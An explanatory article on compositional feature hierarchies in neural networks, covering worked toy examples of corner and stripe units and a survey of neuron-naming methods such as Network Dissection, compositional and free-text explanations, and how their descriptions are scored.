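# Compositional feature hierarchies: when each layer of a network can be described in plain sentences

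## Layers of features and what it means to describe one

A neural network for images is a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last list is the answer, such as the probability that a photograph shows a terrier. People usually describe the layers in between as a hierarchy of features, where a feature is a property of the input that makes part of the network respond. In this account, early layers respond to edges, later ones to corners and curves, and still later ones to wheels or snouts. The hierarchy is compositional because each feature is an arrangement of features from the layer below. If this account is right, someone could write an ordinary sentence for every output of each layer, stating which inputs make it active. A layer is readable when nearly all of its outputs have short sentences of this kind that pass a test on new inputs.

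Researchers disagree about how far trained networks fit the account. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of an image classifier, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) noted that some of their colleagues consider it almost trivial that networks have meaningful features. Others think that networks rely mainly on texture and imperceptible patterns, and that the famous "eye detectors" have been misread. *Zoom In* suggests that the disagreement persists partly because people have no clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that merely correlates with an object. So it helps to start with a case small enough to work out by hand.

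### Units, convolutions and receptive fields

A unit is one numbered output of a layer. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, give the standard formula:

h = F(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the outputs of the layer below, the w's are weights (positive or negative), b is a constant called the bias, and F is a simple nonlinear function. F is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, a negative bias sets a threshold, so the unit "fires" (gives an output above zero) only when the weighted sum exceeds the size of the bias. Training sets the weights and biases, so nobody chooses the features.

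Image networks mostly don't connect every unit to every pixel. A convolution slides one small grid of weights across the whole image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. The result is a map of where the pattern occurs, known as a channel, and for a convolutional layer "unit" normally means a whole channel. The receptive field is the patch of image that can affect a unit's value at one position. A 3×3 grid applied to pixels covers a patch three pixels wide, and a second 3×3 layer on top of it covers five. Pooling, which keeps a single value for each small block of positions, widens the patch faster. That growth is the main structural reason to expect small features low down and large ones higher up. (Hadji and Wildes put the progression from edges to parts to whole objects rather cautiously, as something that people in the field advocate.)

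### A corner, worked out with numbers

Suppose one layer has a unit for short vertical lines and a unit for short horizontal lines. Each outputs 1 where its line is present and 0 elsewhere. A unit in the next layer gives weight 1 to "vertical line above" and weight 1 to "horizontal line to the right", and has bias −1.5. When both lines are present, forming an L-shaped corner, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the unit fires. With only one line, the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero.

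"L-corner" is too narrow a name for this unit, because a vertical line that runs straight through the point with a branch to the right also activates it. The sum is still 0.5, since the unit has no connection to whatever lies below the point. Giving "vertical line below" a weight of −1 lowers the sum to −0.5. An upside-down T still activates the unit, because it has nothing below the point and its horizontal bar extends both ways. Another weight of −1, on "horizontal line to the left", excludes it.

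| Shape at the point | Two positive weights | With −1 for "vertical below" | With −1 for "horizontal left" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-corner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vertical line with a branch to the right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Upside-down T | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three versions are junction detectors, units that respond where two or more lines or edges meet, as in an L, a T or an X. The version with two weights also has a good description, though a longer one: "a vertical line from above meets a horizontal line from the right, whatever else is there". The negative weights make the short name true, so anyone who reads only the strong positive connections will tend to give a unit too narrow a name.

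Real activations are graded, which complicates even the toy example. A faint corner, with both lines at 0.8, gives 0.1. A single stroke that comes down from above and stops at the point, with enough contrast to register as 2.2 instead of 1, gives 0.7. That is more than a proper corner gives, though no corner is there. Naming a feature from its weights therefore also requires knowing how large its inputs get.

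A stripe detector responds to parallel lines or edges that repeat at a regular spacing. A contour detector responds to a continuous line or boundary made of several aligned edge pieces. The vertical-line unit alone is enough to build both, on a 5×5 grid of weights. For stripes, put 1, −1, 1, −1, 1 along the middle row and set the bias to −2.5. Three lines two steps apart give 0.5, a lone line gives nothing, and lines at every step give nothing either because the negative weights cancel them. For a contour, put five 1s down the middle column with a bias of −4.5. An unbroken line gives 0.5, and a line with one piece missing gives zero. The ingredient is the same in both cases and only the arrangement differs. (The contour unit also fires on stripes if one of them runs down the middle. That is no problem for the sentence "a continuous vertical line runs through here", but it falsifies "a lone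 vertical line".)

Something close to this appears in InceptionV1, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Olah and colleagues examined the 5×5 weights from an early curve unit to a more sophisticated curve unit with the same orientation. The positive weights trace a curve, and small negative or zero weights surround it. The later unit therefore adds up evidence, at each point along the curve, of a short piece of curve tangent to it, while early units for the opposite orientation lower the sum. This makes the later unit a detector of bent contours, which training produced even though nobody specified that the network should detect curves.

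### Three different claims about a layer

A person who claims to have described a layer may mean any of these:

- Each unit has a name.
- Each name follows from the names and weights below it.
- The whole layer has a short summary, such as "corners at eight orientations".

The two-weight corner unit shows that a unit's name may not follow from its weights. Suppose the test photographs contain many L-corners and few branches or crosses. An observer who looks only at which photographs make the unit fire will call it an L-corner unit, and that name will be nearly always right on those photographs. But the weights give a longer description, and the name will fail on street maps, where branches and crosses are common. Conversely, a unit with sixty middling weights has a complete derivation but no name that fits in a sentence.

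Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve circuit by hand, following their own account of how it works, and report that the handmade units substantially mimic the original ones. They concede that the original units have many smaller incoming weights whose role they don't understand.

A short summary of a layer also requires its units to resemble one another. Rotating the corner unit's weights in steps of 45 degrees (with diagonal lines available in the layer below) gives eight units that one phrase can describe. If a layer instead had one corner unit, one stripe unit and one unit for red patches, its shortest summary would be a list of the three, even if their names and derivations were flawless. The curve units form a family of similar units. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image that excited one of them, that unit gradually stopped firing and the unit for the next orientation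 started, and this continued around the full circle. The weights rotate in the same way from unit to unit. A summary might hold even if single units can't be named accurately, if a layer spreads its eight corners over polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things.

### What a description has to get right

The two basic tests of a description are precision and recall. Precision is the share of inputs that fit the description among those that make the unit fire. Recall is the share of inputs that make the unit fire among those that fit the description. For the two-weight corner unit, "L-corner" has perfect recall, because every L makes the unit fire, but imperfect precision, because branches and crosses do too. "There is a vertical line above the point" has perfect precision when the inputs are 0 or 1, but bad recall.

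*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates why neither test is enough alone. Its imaginary unit fires for pets, and the test set contains six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The paper uses the two terms the other way round, because it treats the description as a predictor of the unit rather than the unit as a detector of the thing described. The table gives the paper's numbers under the definitions above. Its last column is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pictures where the unit fires and the description holds, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

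| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets a perfect score on precision and "dog" gets one on recall, so only a score that combines the two identifies "pet" as the best description. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this on real units by corrupting the labels of a good description to see whether its score fell. When they added random labels until the description covered twice as many inputs, the precision score did not fall for any of the units. When they deleted half the labels, the recall score fell for about 46% of the units.

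This matters because a very common check measures little besides precision. Experimenters show people the images that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the description fits. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) argues that these ratings leave out weaker activations and don't show whether every input that fits the description activates the unit. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested 300 machine-written descriptions of units in the language model GPT-2 XL, using a measure that combines precision and recall. All 300 had scored at least 0.8 in an earlier evaluation. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the descriptions did relatively poorly on the combined test, probably because the earlier evaluation had drawn half its samples from the strongest activations.

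Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features that look readable fail on recall in a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned list. For each feature, they had a second language model write ten new texts resembling those that activate it, and counted how many of the ten also activated it. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. These failures weren't caused by poor texts. Human judges who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83% for further real examples. The share of features with poor recall is small, but the researchers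 had already filtered out rare features and those that depend on long context, which may have lowered it.

Weak activations are harder to interpret than either of these scores suggests. *Curve detectors*, by Cammarata and colleagues, tests a single curve unit of InceptionV1 on over 800 images that Cammarata sorted by hand without seeing the activations. Strong activations reliably meant curves. But the unit fires in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and they estimate that most images that count as curves activate it weakly or not at all. They chose not to publish a precision-recall curve because those cases, and labelling errors among them, would dominate the recall figure. Instead, they weighted each activation by its size, and on that measure curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. They argue that much of the rest is labelling error, since pictures of what activated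 the unit showed faint curves in images that Cammarata had marked as having none. That's plausible, but it means using the unit's activations to correct the labels that were meant to test it.

A description of a unit should also fit the unit's effect on later layers. An L-corner is the bottom left corner of a rectangle, so a unit for window frames should have a positive weight from the L-corner unit at the bottom left of its grid. If the L-corner unit's largest outgoing weights led to a unit for tartan, "L-corner" would still describe its inputs correctly but would miss most of what it does. The curve units meet this test, since their outputs go to units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. Olah and colleagues count this among seven lines of evidence for the curve units. The other six are images optimised to excite the unit, photographs, drawn curves, rotated photographs, incoming weights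 and the handmade copy. They acknowledge that even all seven together don't rule out the possibility that the units also respond, rarely, to something else.

### Parts and kinds

"Hierarchy" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. One is a hierarchy of parts, such as a window that contains corners, which in turn contain edges. A unit that detects the whole needs its parts in the right places. If four corner units each output 0.5, a window unit with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −1.75 fires when all four corners are present and stays at zero when one is missing. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a car unit whose weights favour wheels at the bottom of its grid and car windows at the top.

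Animal, dog and terrier form a hierarchy of kinds rather than parts, so a unit for a general kind should fire when any one of its specific kinds is present. Changing the bias is enough to get this behavior. With weights of 1 from "terrier" and 1 from "spaniel", a unit with a bias of −1.5 needs both inputs to fire, while one with a bias of −0.5 needs only one. Real networks combine the two operations. The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 assembles left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways, then merges them into units that fire for either orientation.

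When describing a feature in terms of its parts, the typical mistake is to leave one out or ignore where it has to be, as with the branch below the L. When describing a kind, the typical mistake is to pick the wrong level, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to pets. Tian and colleagues discuss a version of this problem that comes from how the unit itself behaves. SAE training rewards having few features active at a time, so a parent feature such as "math" may be inactive on texts where a child feature such as "algebra" is active. "Mathematics" is then too general a description for the parent, but no one would write the accurate one ("mathematics, apart from the branches that have features of their own") unprompted. Parent and child are both features of the same layer here, so a hierarchy of kinds can fit inside one layer, whereas parts and wholes generally need successive layers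 with growing receptive fields.

### A definition that covers every layer

Most attempts to build readable networks have not made the whole hierarchy readable. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, complained that earlier work either analysed networks after training or imposed human concepts on "only one of the intermediate layers". They wanted a network that classifies a handwritten digit by detecting edges, then corners, then the digit, with every step open to inspection.

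Their definition compares how a person and a network process the same input in steps. The network is interpretable by the person on that input if each of its intermediate results lies within a small distance δ of a corresponding step in the person's processing, which may also include additional steps. The share of inputs for which this holds is u. A "completely human-interpretable model" ideally has δ = 0 and u = 1.

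Pan and Zhang admit that nobody can check this directly. One person might see a 4 as an angle with an upright stroke across it, another as a stroke plus a cross, and a third might just see a 4. So instead of making the comparison, they ask a user to look at each unit's activations on sample images and say whether they correspond to something meaningful. They train one layer at a time, freezing the units the user accepts and retraining the rest with penalties for being active too often and for duplicating accepted units. They repeat this until the user has accepted every unit or a round adds no new ones.

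In a network with two intermediate layers, of 10 and 20 units, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, the first layer's features were lines at various angles. The second layer had more lines and some compound shapes, including an angle that occurs in 2, 4 and 5. The network was 98.4% accurate, the same as an ordinary network of that size.

The definition's main advance over a single layer of concepts is that it applies to every layer. The procedure is less strict than the definition. Training can stop with some units still unapproved, the published algorithm has no step that removes them, and Pan and Zhang show only a selection of units for MNIST. Users also approve a unit by judging its precision by eye, on whatever images are on the screen. The procedure includes no test of recall and no written sentence that a second person could check.

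## Methods for naming units

The simplest way to name a unit is to look at the images that activate it most. A researcher runs many images through the network, sorts them by the unit's response, crops the top ones to the patch that caused the response, and writes down what the patches share. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes the version of this method behind many claims that convolutional networks contain "object detectors". Raters look at the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly. If 50 of them show a lamp, the unit's precision for "lamp" is 50/60, or 0.83. A unit counts as a detector if its precision is above 0.75.

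Researchers often add synthesised images, which don't depend on what the photo collection contains. A program works out which small change to an image would raise the unit's activation, makes the change, and repeats. Without other constraints, this tends to produce unrecognisable noise. Gale and colleagues therefore used a version that adjusts the input of an image generator over 200 steps and rewards realism and variety as well as activation.

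They then tested whether people can name units in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, from such pictures. Five or six people looked at 100 synthesised images for each unit and decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. For the output units, each of which stands for one category, 71% of answers were "yes", compared with 22% for the fifth convolutional layer. In that layer, at least 80% of people saw a common object for only 4% of the units. Everyone saw dogs in the images for one of these units, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but its average activation was highest for the category "monitor".

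The wording of the question partly explains this result. The training examples taught participants to answer "no" when the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfect corner detector would have counted as having no name. The result is evidence against describing units in hidden layers with object names, but it provides little evidence about whether those units detect simpler features such as corners.

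### A fixed list: Network Dissection

A person's label is hard to reproduce and slow to obtain. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person with a list of concepts and a score. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect images in which the regions showing each concept carry a label. Their collection, Broden, has about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.
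2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
3. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of all these activations exceed.
4. Scale each activation map up to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
5. For each concept, add up the overlap between the marked and labelled regions over all images, and divide by the total area that either covers. This is the IoU.
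6. Keep the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if the score exceeds 0.04.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. When the two regions are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their area, so a "bus detector" may have about 92% of its active region outside buses. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold affects how many units count as detectors but not how networks rank. The low threshold therefore matters less for ranking networks, which was their main purpose, than for describing a single unit accurately.

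The score also depends on the size of the labelled region. Suppose an L-corner unit fires only on a 4×4 patch at the bottom left corner of every window. If each window is 16×16 pixels, the overlap is 16 pixels and the combined area is 256, so the IoU is 0.0625. If "corner" isn't on the list of concepts, Network Dissection labels the unit a window detector. If the windows are 24×24 pixels, the IoU is 16/576, or 0.028, and Network Dissection doesn't count the unit as a detector of anything. The unit behaves the same way in both cases, and neither result describes it well.

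Even a concept on the list can't score high if it covers much of the image. The marked region covers about 0.5% of the image area, so a concept that covers 10% can't score above 0.05. Broden assigns every pixel one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9%. A unit that fires only on that colour would barely pass the threshold.

Bau and colleagues warn that a unit won't score well if its concept is missing from Broden. A fixed list works better when its entries are the same sort of thing as the features. For DNA, biologists have catalogues of motifs, the short patterns of letters that regulatory proteins recognise. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) uses one of these catalogues to name units in a network that reads 512 letters of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible that stretch is in 12 types of embryonic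 cell. A filter in the network's first layer spans 21 letters, about the right scale for a motif.

The study first uses a statistical test to find units, singly or in clusters, that carry information about differences between cell types beyond what the rest of the layer provides. The test selects 112 of the 352 units in the five convolutional layers. For each selected unit and cell type, the researchers take the 500 stretches of DNA where the unit contributes most to the prediction. They trace that contribution back to individual letters, group the recurring patterns, and compare them with 1,019 motifs from the JASPAR catalogue. First-layer units match the motifs of proteins with known roles in the corresponding cells, such as GATA2 in endoderm, TFAP2E in neural crest and TP73 in epidermis.

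The network received no information about motifs in training, so this agreement is decent evidence that the names are meaningful. But the statistical guarantee covers only the choice of units, and the paper calls the matching descriptive. The procedure reports the motif with the lowest p-value, so it could give a pattern that is in no catalogue the name of the most similar known motif.

### Formulas: Compositional Explanations

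Mu and Andreas, in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), kept Network Dissection's threshold and score but allowed AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search. It scores every single concept, keeps the ten best, extends each of these with another concept, keeps the ten best results, and continues up to a maximum length. Their example is unit 483 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network they took from a scene recognition task:

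| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| blue | 0.006 |
| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

(Another figure in the paper gives 0.13 for the last formula.) "Water" alone accounts for most of the score, and the two extra terms together add 0.02. "Water that isn't blue" is still more informative than "water", provided it's true.

Over the layer's 512 units, the average IoU rises from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For regions of equal size, the shared area rises from about 11% of each region to 18%. Longer formulas match the units better, but most of the average unit's activity still falls outside them. Mu and Andreas suggest that noisy activations, unit errors, and concepts missing from Broden may be the reasons.

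Formulas also become hard to read. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula reaches 0.17 by listing bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and excluding football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas give a good plain description of this, general sports fields except football fields, but they wrote it themselves after reading the formula.

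They inspected the ten-concept formulas of 128 units by hand and judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination. The other 31% fired for some unrelated things. Among the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words were related in meaning, such as several kinds of tower. Ten detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, like the water unit. For the remaining 28, the images had something in common that the words did not. For example, the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belongs to a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

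The search itself can also produce a misleading formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give a small example with six positions in an image and three unnamed concepts. It's easier to follow with invented names:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | |
| wheel | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – | 2/4 |
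| metal | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes | 2/5 |
| black | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes | 2/5 |

A search that keeps only the best formula at each step can miss a better one. For example, it might start with "wheel", move to "wheel AND metal", which scores 2/3, and stop there because adding "black" in any way lowers the score. It would miss "(black AND NOT metal) OR wheel", which scores 3/4, because "black AND NOT metal" scores only 1/3 by itself. A reader would conclude from the search's result that the unit detects metal wheels, while the better formula suggests wheels together with their tyres.

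Keeping ten formulas instead of one makes such misses less likely but doesn't rule them out. La Rosa and Gilpin built a search guaranteed to find the best formula, and showed that 10–40% of earlier results were suboptimal when they involved overlapping concepts. So it's risky to read much into a single "AND NOT" in a published formula.

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user type in any concepts, and an image model that accepts free text marks where each one appears. On another ResNet-18 for scenes, they compared the model's regions with human-marked ones, using the same vocabulary. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's regions and 0.070 with the human ones. For the weakest, it was 0.212 and 0.219, respectively. A user who sees "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" can now add "vertical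 rail" and search again, but they have to think of that concept themselves, and the image model has to be able to find rails.

### Free text, and how to score it

Free-text methods do not use a list. For image networks, *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes a progression from early methods that relied on human annotations, such as MILAN by Hernandez and colleagues, to fully automatic ones, such as CLIP-Dissect by Oikarinen and Weng. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Later work on language models follows Bills and colleagues, who in 2023 gave GPT-4 text excerpts that activate a neuron in GPT-2 and had it write the neuron's description.

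A free-form description has no labelled region to compare with, so it needs a different kind of score. Bills and colleagues used simulation scoring, in which a second model reads the description and, without seeing the real activations, predicts how active the neuron is on each word of a text. The score measures how well the predictions track the real values, for instance by their correlation.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the words of "my dog chased a wolf" are 0, 8, 0, 0 and 2. Given the description "dogs", the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the description misses one of the two words that activate the neuron. The IoU between the words that activate the neuron and the words predicted to do so is 1/2. A description can get a high correlation by predicting the large activations well, which may be what someone wants, even if it misses a whole class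 of inputs that activate the neuron more weakly.

A test that takes less compute has a model sort examples. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model sees up to five of the examples that activate a feature most strongly, each an image with text, and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". A model then receives the description with a mixture of other activating examples and random ones, and marks which fit. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In early results, adding heatmaps that highlight the relevant part of the image typically raised F1 by about 0.2. The heatmaps appear in both the writing and sorting steps, so better descriptions may explain only part of the gain.

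Random examples also make the test easy. Suppose a unit fires only for terriers, its description is "dogs", and one in fifty random pictures shows a dog. With 50 activating and 50 random pictures, the judge correctly accepts all 50 terriers and wrongly accepts one other dog, for an F1 of 0.99. The description is much too broad, but the test includes hardly any pictures that could reveal this, such as pictures of spaniels.

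### Describing what a feature changes

All these methods describe what activates a unit. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to describe features of language models by their effect on the output.

VocabProj, which takes less compute than TokenChange, multiplies the feature's direction in the model's activations by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores. This gives one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. An explainer model then generates a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange runs 32 random prompts through the model with the feature fixed at a high value and records which tokens' scores change most.

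Gur-Arieh and colleagues then test every description twice. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues open-ended prompts, and do the same with two random features. A judge has to pick which of the three sets of texts matches the description, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

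Descriptions from activating examples generally did better on the input test, and output-centred ones did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining all the evidence usually did best on both. For Gemma-2, the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6–10%. For example, one feature activates on text about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these point to trade wars and bidding wars, which neither observation would suggest alone.

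Among 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests, the descriptions from activating inputs and from VocabProj were similar for 41. For 23, the two covered different aspects of the feature and together gave a fuller description. For another 23, the VocabProj description was more general, and for the remaining 13 the two had no clear relation. The input test is lenient, since a description passes if sentences that match it activate the feature even slightly more than neutral sentences do.

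The output methods can also name features that seem inactive because no text in the usual dataset activates them. These features have no activating examples, so they can't be described from examples. The researchers used the output-centred descriptions and tokens to build new prompts, which activated 62% of such features in the model's main stream of activations but only 9% of those in its MLP layers (the blocks of ordinary units inside each layer).

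Methods that name a unit by its effect on the output depend on the model's vocabulary, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, and may struggle with features that are hard to put into words, such as position in a text. In an image classifier, the outputs are category names. An early unit that detects corners affects hundreds of categories through several layers, so its effect on the output is unlikely to suggest a good name for it. Its weights to the next layer are probably more useful.

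### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Lad and colleagues applied free-text naming to neurons in macaques. The study covers 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where neurons respond to edges at particular angles, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area that combines shape, colour and texture.

The researchers used a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network fitted to its recorded responses that predicts its response to any image, because a monkey can't view a million photographs. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through each twin and took the 15 with the highest predicted responses. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, they also took the 15 with the lowest. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for every selected image, then compared the captions and described what excites or suppresses the neuron.

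To test a description, they had Gemini turn it into several prompts for an image generator. They shifted, rotated and resized each generated picture to find the strongest effect on the twin, then compared that effect with the twin's responses to ordinary photographs. As a control, they ran the same search on random images. The table shows the share of neurons that reached each threshold.

| Area and aim | Threshold | Images from descriptions | Random images |
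|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excite | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, excite | above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0% |
| V4, suppress | below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, excite | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppress | below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The gap between the last two columns is large, so the descriptions contain information about the neurons. In V1, the descriptions also identify edge orientation and line spacing, which neuroscientists already knew mattered there, although nobody had set the program to look for either.

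These percentages come from a narrow test. A description passes if the best image generated from it reaches the threshold, even if many other images that fit it barely activate the neuron. The researchers also kept only neurons whose responses the twins predicted well, which was 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4, and they tested the descriptions on the twins rather than on the animals. Lad and colleagues add that the captioner, the image generator and the V4 twin all learned from data that overlaps heavily with ImageNet. Some of the success may therefore reflect what these models have in common.

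Neurons with similar responses also tended to get similar descriptions, which matters for anyone who hopes to summarise a whole layer. The correlation between response similarity and description similarity was 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. Both correlations are well above chance, but a map of either area drawn from the descriptions alone would be rough.

### Whiskers, rails and corners

Naming methods have the most trouble with mid-level shapes. In the fifth layer of InceptionV1, Network Dissection's best match for unit 372 is "cat", but researchers who examined the unit by hand concluded that it detects whiskers pointing left. Such whiskers are usually on a cat, but "cat" implies that the unit also fires on a cat's back or tail, and on a cat whose visible whiskers point right. Many units in the same layer seem to detect curves, boundaries or divots (small dents in an outline). Network Dissection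 weakly matches them to other concepts, often objects that such an early layer is unlikely to recognise.

A longer list of objects wouldn't fix this, because Broden merges labels that differ only in position, so "left front cat leg" becomes "cat" and "leg". Direction is what distinguishes the whisker unit from one for whiskers that point right. There is a similar mismatch in AlexNet, where Bau and colleagues' method labelled a unit "crosswalk" and a human had written "horizontal lines". A unit for horizontal lines should respond to window blinds and a crosswalk unit should not, so testing the unit on a picture of blinds would be a quick way to choose between the two descriptions.

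Formulas can at least hint at a shape. Cradles, buses and fire escapes have little in common except rails, so a person can infer the shape from the odd combination. Free text can name it directly, as "vertical rails", but Lad and colleagues note that the vision-language models that write such text tend to focus on objects and scenes, and have trouble comparing many images whose common feature is an orientation or a contour. The monkey study therefore compares captions rather than pictures. Its prompt also requires visual terms, so that the model describes a dark, glossy sphere with a bright highlight rather than "an eye".

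Orientation remains a weak point. The descriptions often failed to specify a feature's position, size or angle, and the search over positions and rotations compensated for these omissions. For example, if the neuron responded to an L-corner and the generator drew the corner slightly tilted, the search could straighten it, and the description would pass without stating the angle. When a unit's neighbours detect the same corner at other angles, the angle is most of what its description needs to convey.

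### Do the names survive stricter tests?

Gale and colleagues examined a unit in one of AlexNet's later layers that looks like a detector of monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 0.98. The test set contains 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 are only 5% of the total, and 72 monarchs don't activate the unit at all. With a lower threshold, chosen to best balance catching monarchs and rejecting other images, over 99% of the images that pass don't show monarchs.

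That last figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because monarchs are a tiny fraction of the 721,536 photographs. If a tenth of the other photographs pass the threshold, they outnumber the butterflies by about 58 to one. A unit can therefore be far better than chance at separating monarchs from other images and still be wrong nearly every time it fires. The 5% is harder to explain away. Even the best unit in AlexNet ranked only 8% of the images in its category above every image from other categories.

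Units identified by Network Dissection did no better. Gale and colleagues checked the 60 ImageNet photographs that most activated the top-scoring "bus" unit in each of three networks. All three units had a precision below 0.75, and at least one scored zero. This comparison is a little unfair because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so responding to a bus in the background of a photograph labelled as something else counts as a mistake. Network Dissection instead measures how much a unit's activation overlaps with the part of the picture that shows the bus.

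Machine-written descriptions have similar problems. One critique tested 300 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons produced by Bills and colleagues' method, and they did relatively poorly on a combined measure of precision and recall. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the critique also found that these neurons lack causal influence on the concepts their descriptions mention.

One reply comes from Bau and colleagues, who found that randomly mixing a layer's units destroys most of the matches, so the names do reflect something about individual units. Another comes from Lad and colleagues, who argue that neurons can look uninterpretable because researchers have shown them too few images, and that selectivity may appear with a wider range. That may be true of neurons in a laboratory, but it doesn't apply to the monarch unit, which Gale and colleagues tested on hundreds of thousands of photographs.

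Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They also suggest that the monarch unit responds strongly to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories. If so, "monarch butterfly" is the wrong description of the unit, but another may be right, perhaps "a pattern of orange and black". Testing that would require images labelled for the pattern rather than the butterfly.

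## The first five layers of an image classifier, described

Names such as "monarch butterfly" are hard to check because so much else tends to appear in a photograph with a butterfly. Names are easier to check in the early layers, where each unit covers a small patch of the image, the units that feed it often have names already, and anyone can compare a proposed description with the weights. In 2020, Olah and colleagues' team at OpenAI published a catalogue of the first 1,056 units of InceptionV1, the network with the curve units. The catalogue covers five whole layers, so it is close to a direct test of whether a layer can be described.

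For each unit, the researchers looked at images optimised to excite it, the photographs that activate it most, and its strongest weights to and from the neighbouring layers. They then sorted each layer's units into families, such as the curve units, whose members detect small variations of the same thing. They spent only a few minutes on many of the units, though some later became the subject of whole articles.

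The five layers are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. The first three contain 320 units in total, mixed3a contains 256, and mixed3b contains 480.

### Edges and colours

Most units in conv2d0 are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast units. A Gabor filter is a small patch of weights in which positive and negative bands alternate at some angle. A fair description of one is "there is an edge here at roughly this angle, with the light side on the left". Colour-contrast units respond where one colour meets a near-opposite one, such as blue against yellow.

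Even these descriptions are approximate. The filters are messier in InceptionV1 than in other networks, probably because the training signal reached the earliest layers poorly. (The network predates batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which make deep networks much easier to train.)

A Gabor filter also misses edges that a person would expect it to catch. Take a very small one that covers three pixels in a row with weights −1, 2 and −1. Gabor filters usually come in pairs that are negatives of each other, so there is a partner with weights 1, −2 and 1. If a light pixel is 1 and a dark pixel is 0, the two filters give these sums:

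| Pixels | First filter | Partner | Total after ReLU on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (light to dark) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 (light to dark, one pixel over) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 (dark to light) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 (dark to light, one pixel over) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 (no edge) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 (thin light line) | 2 | −2 | 2 |

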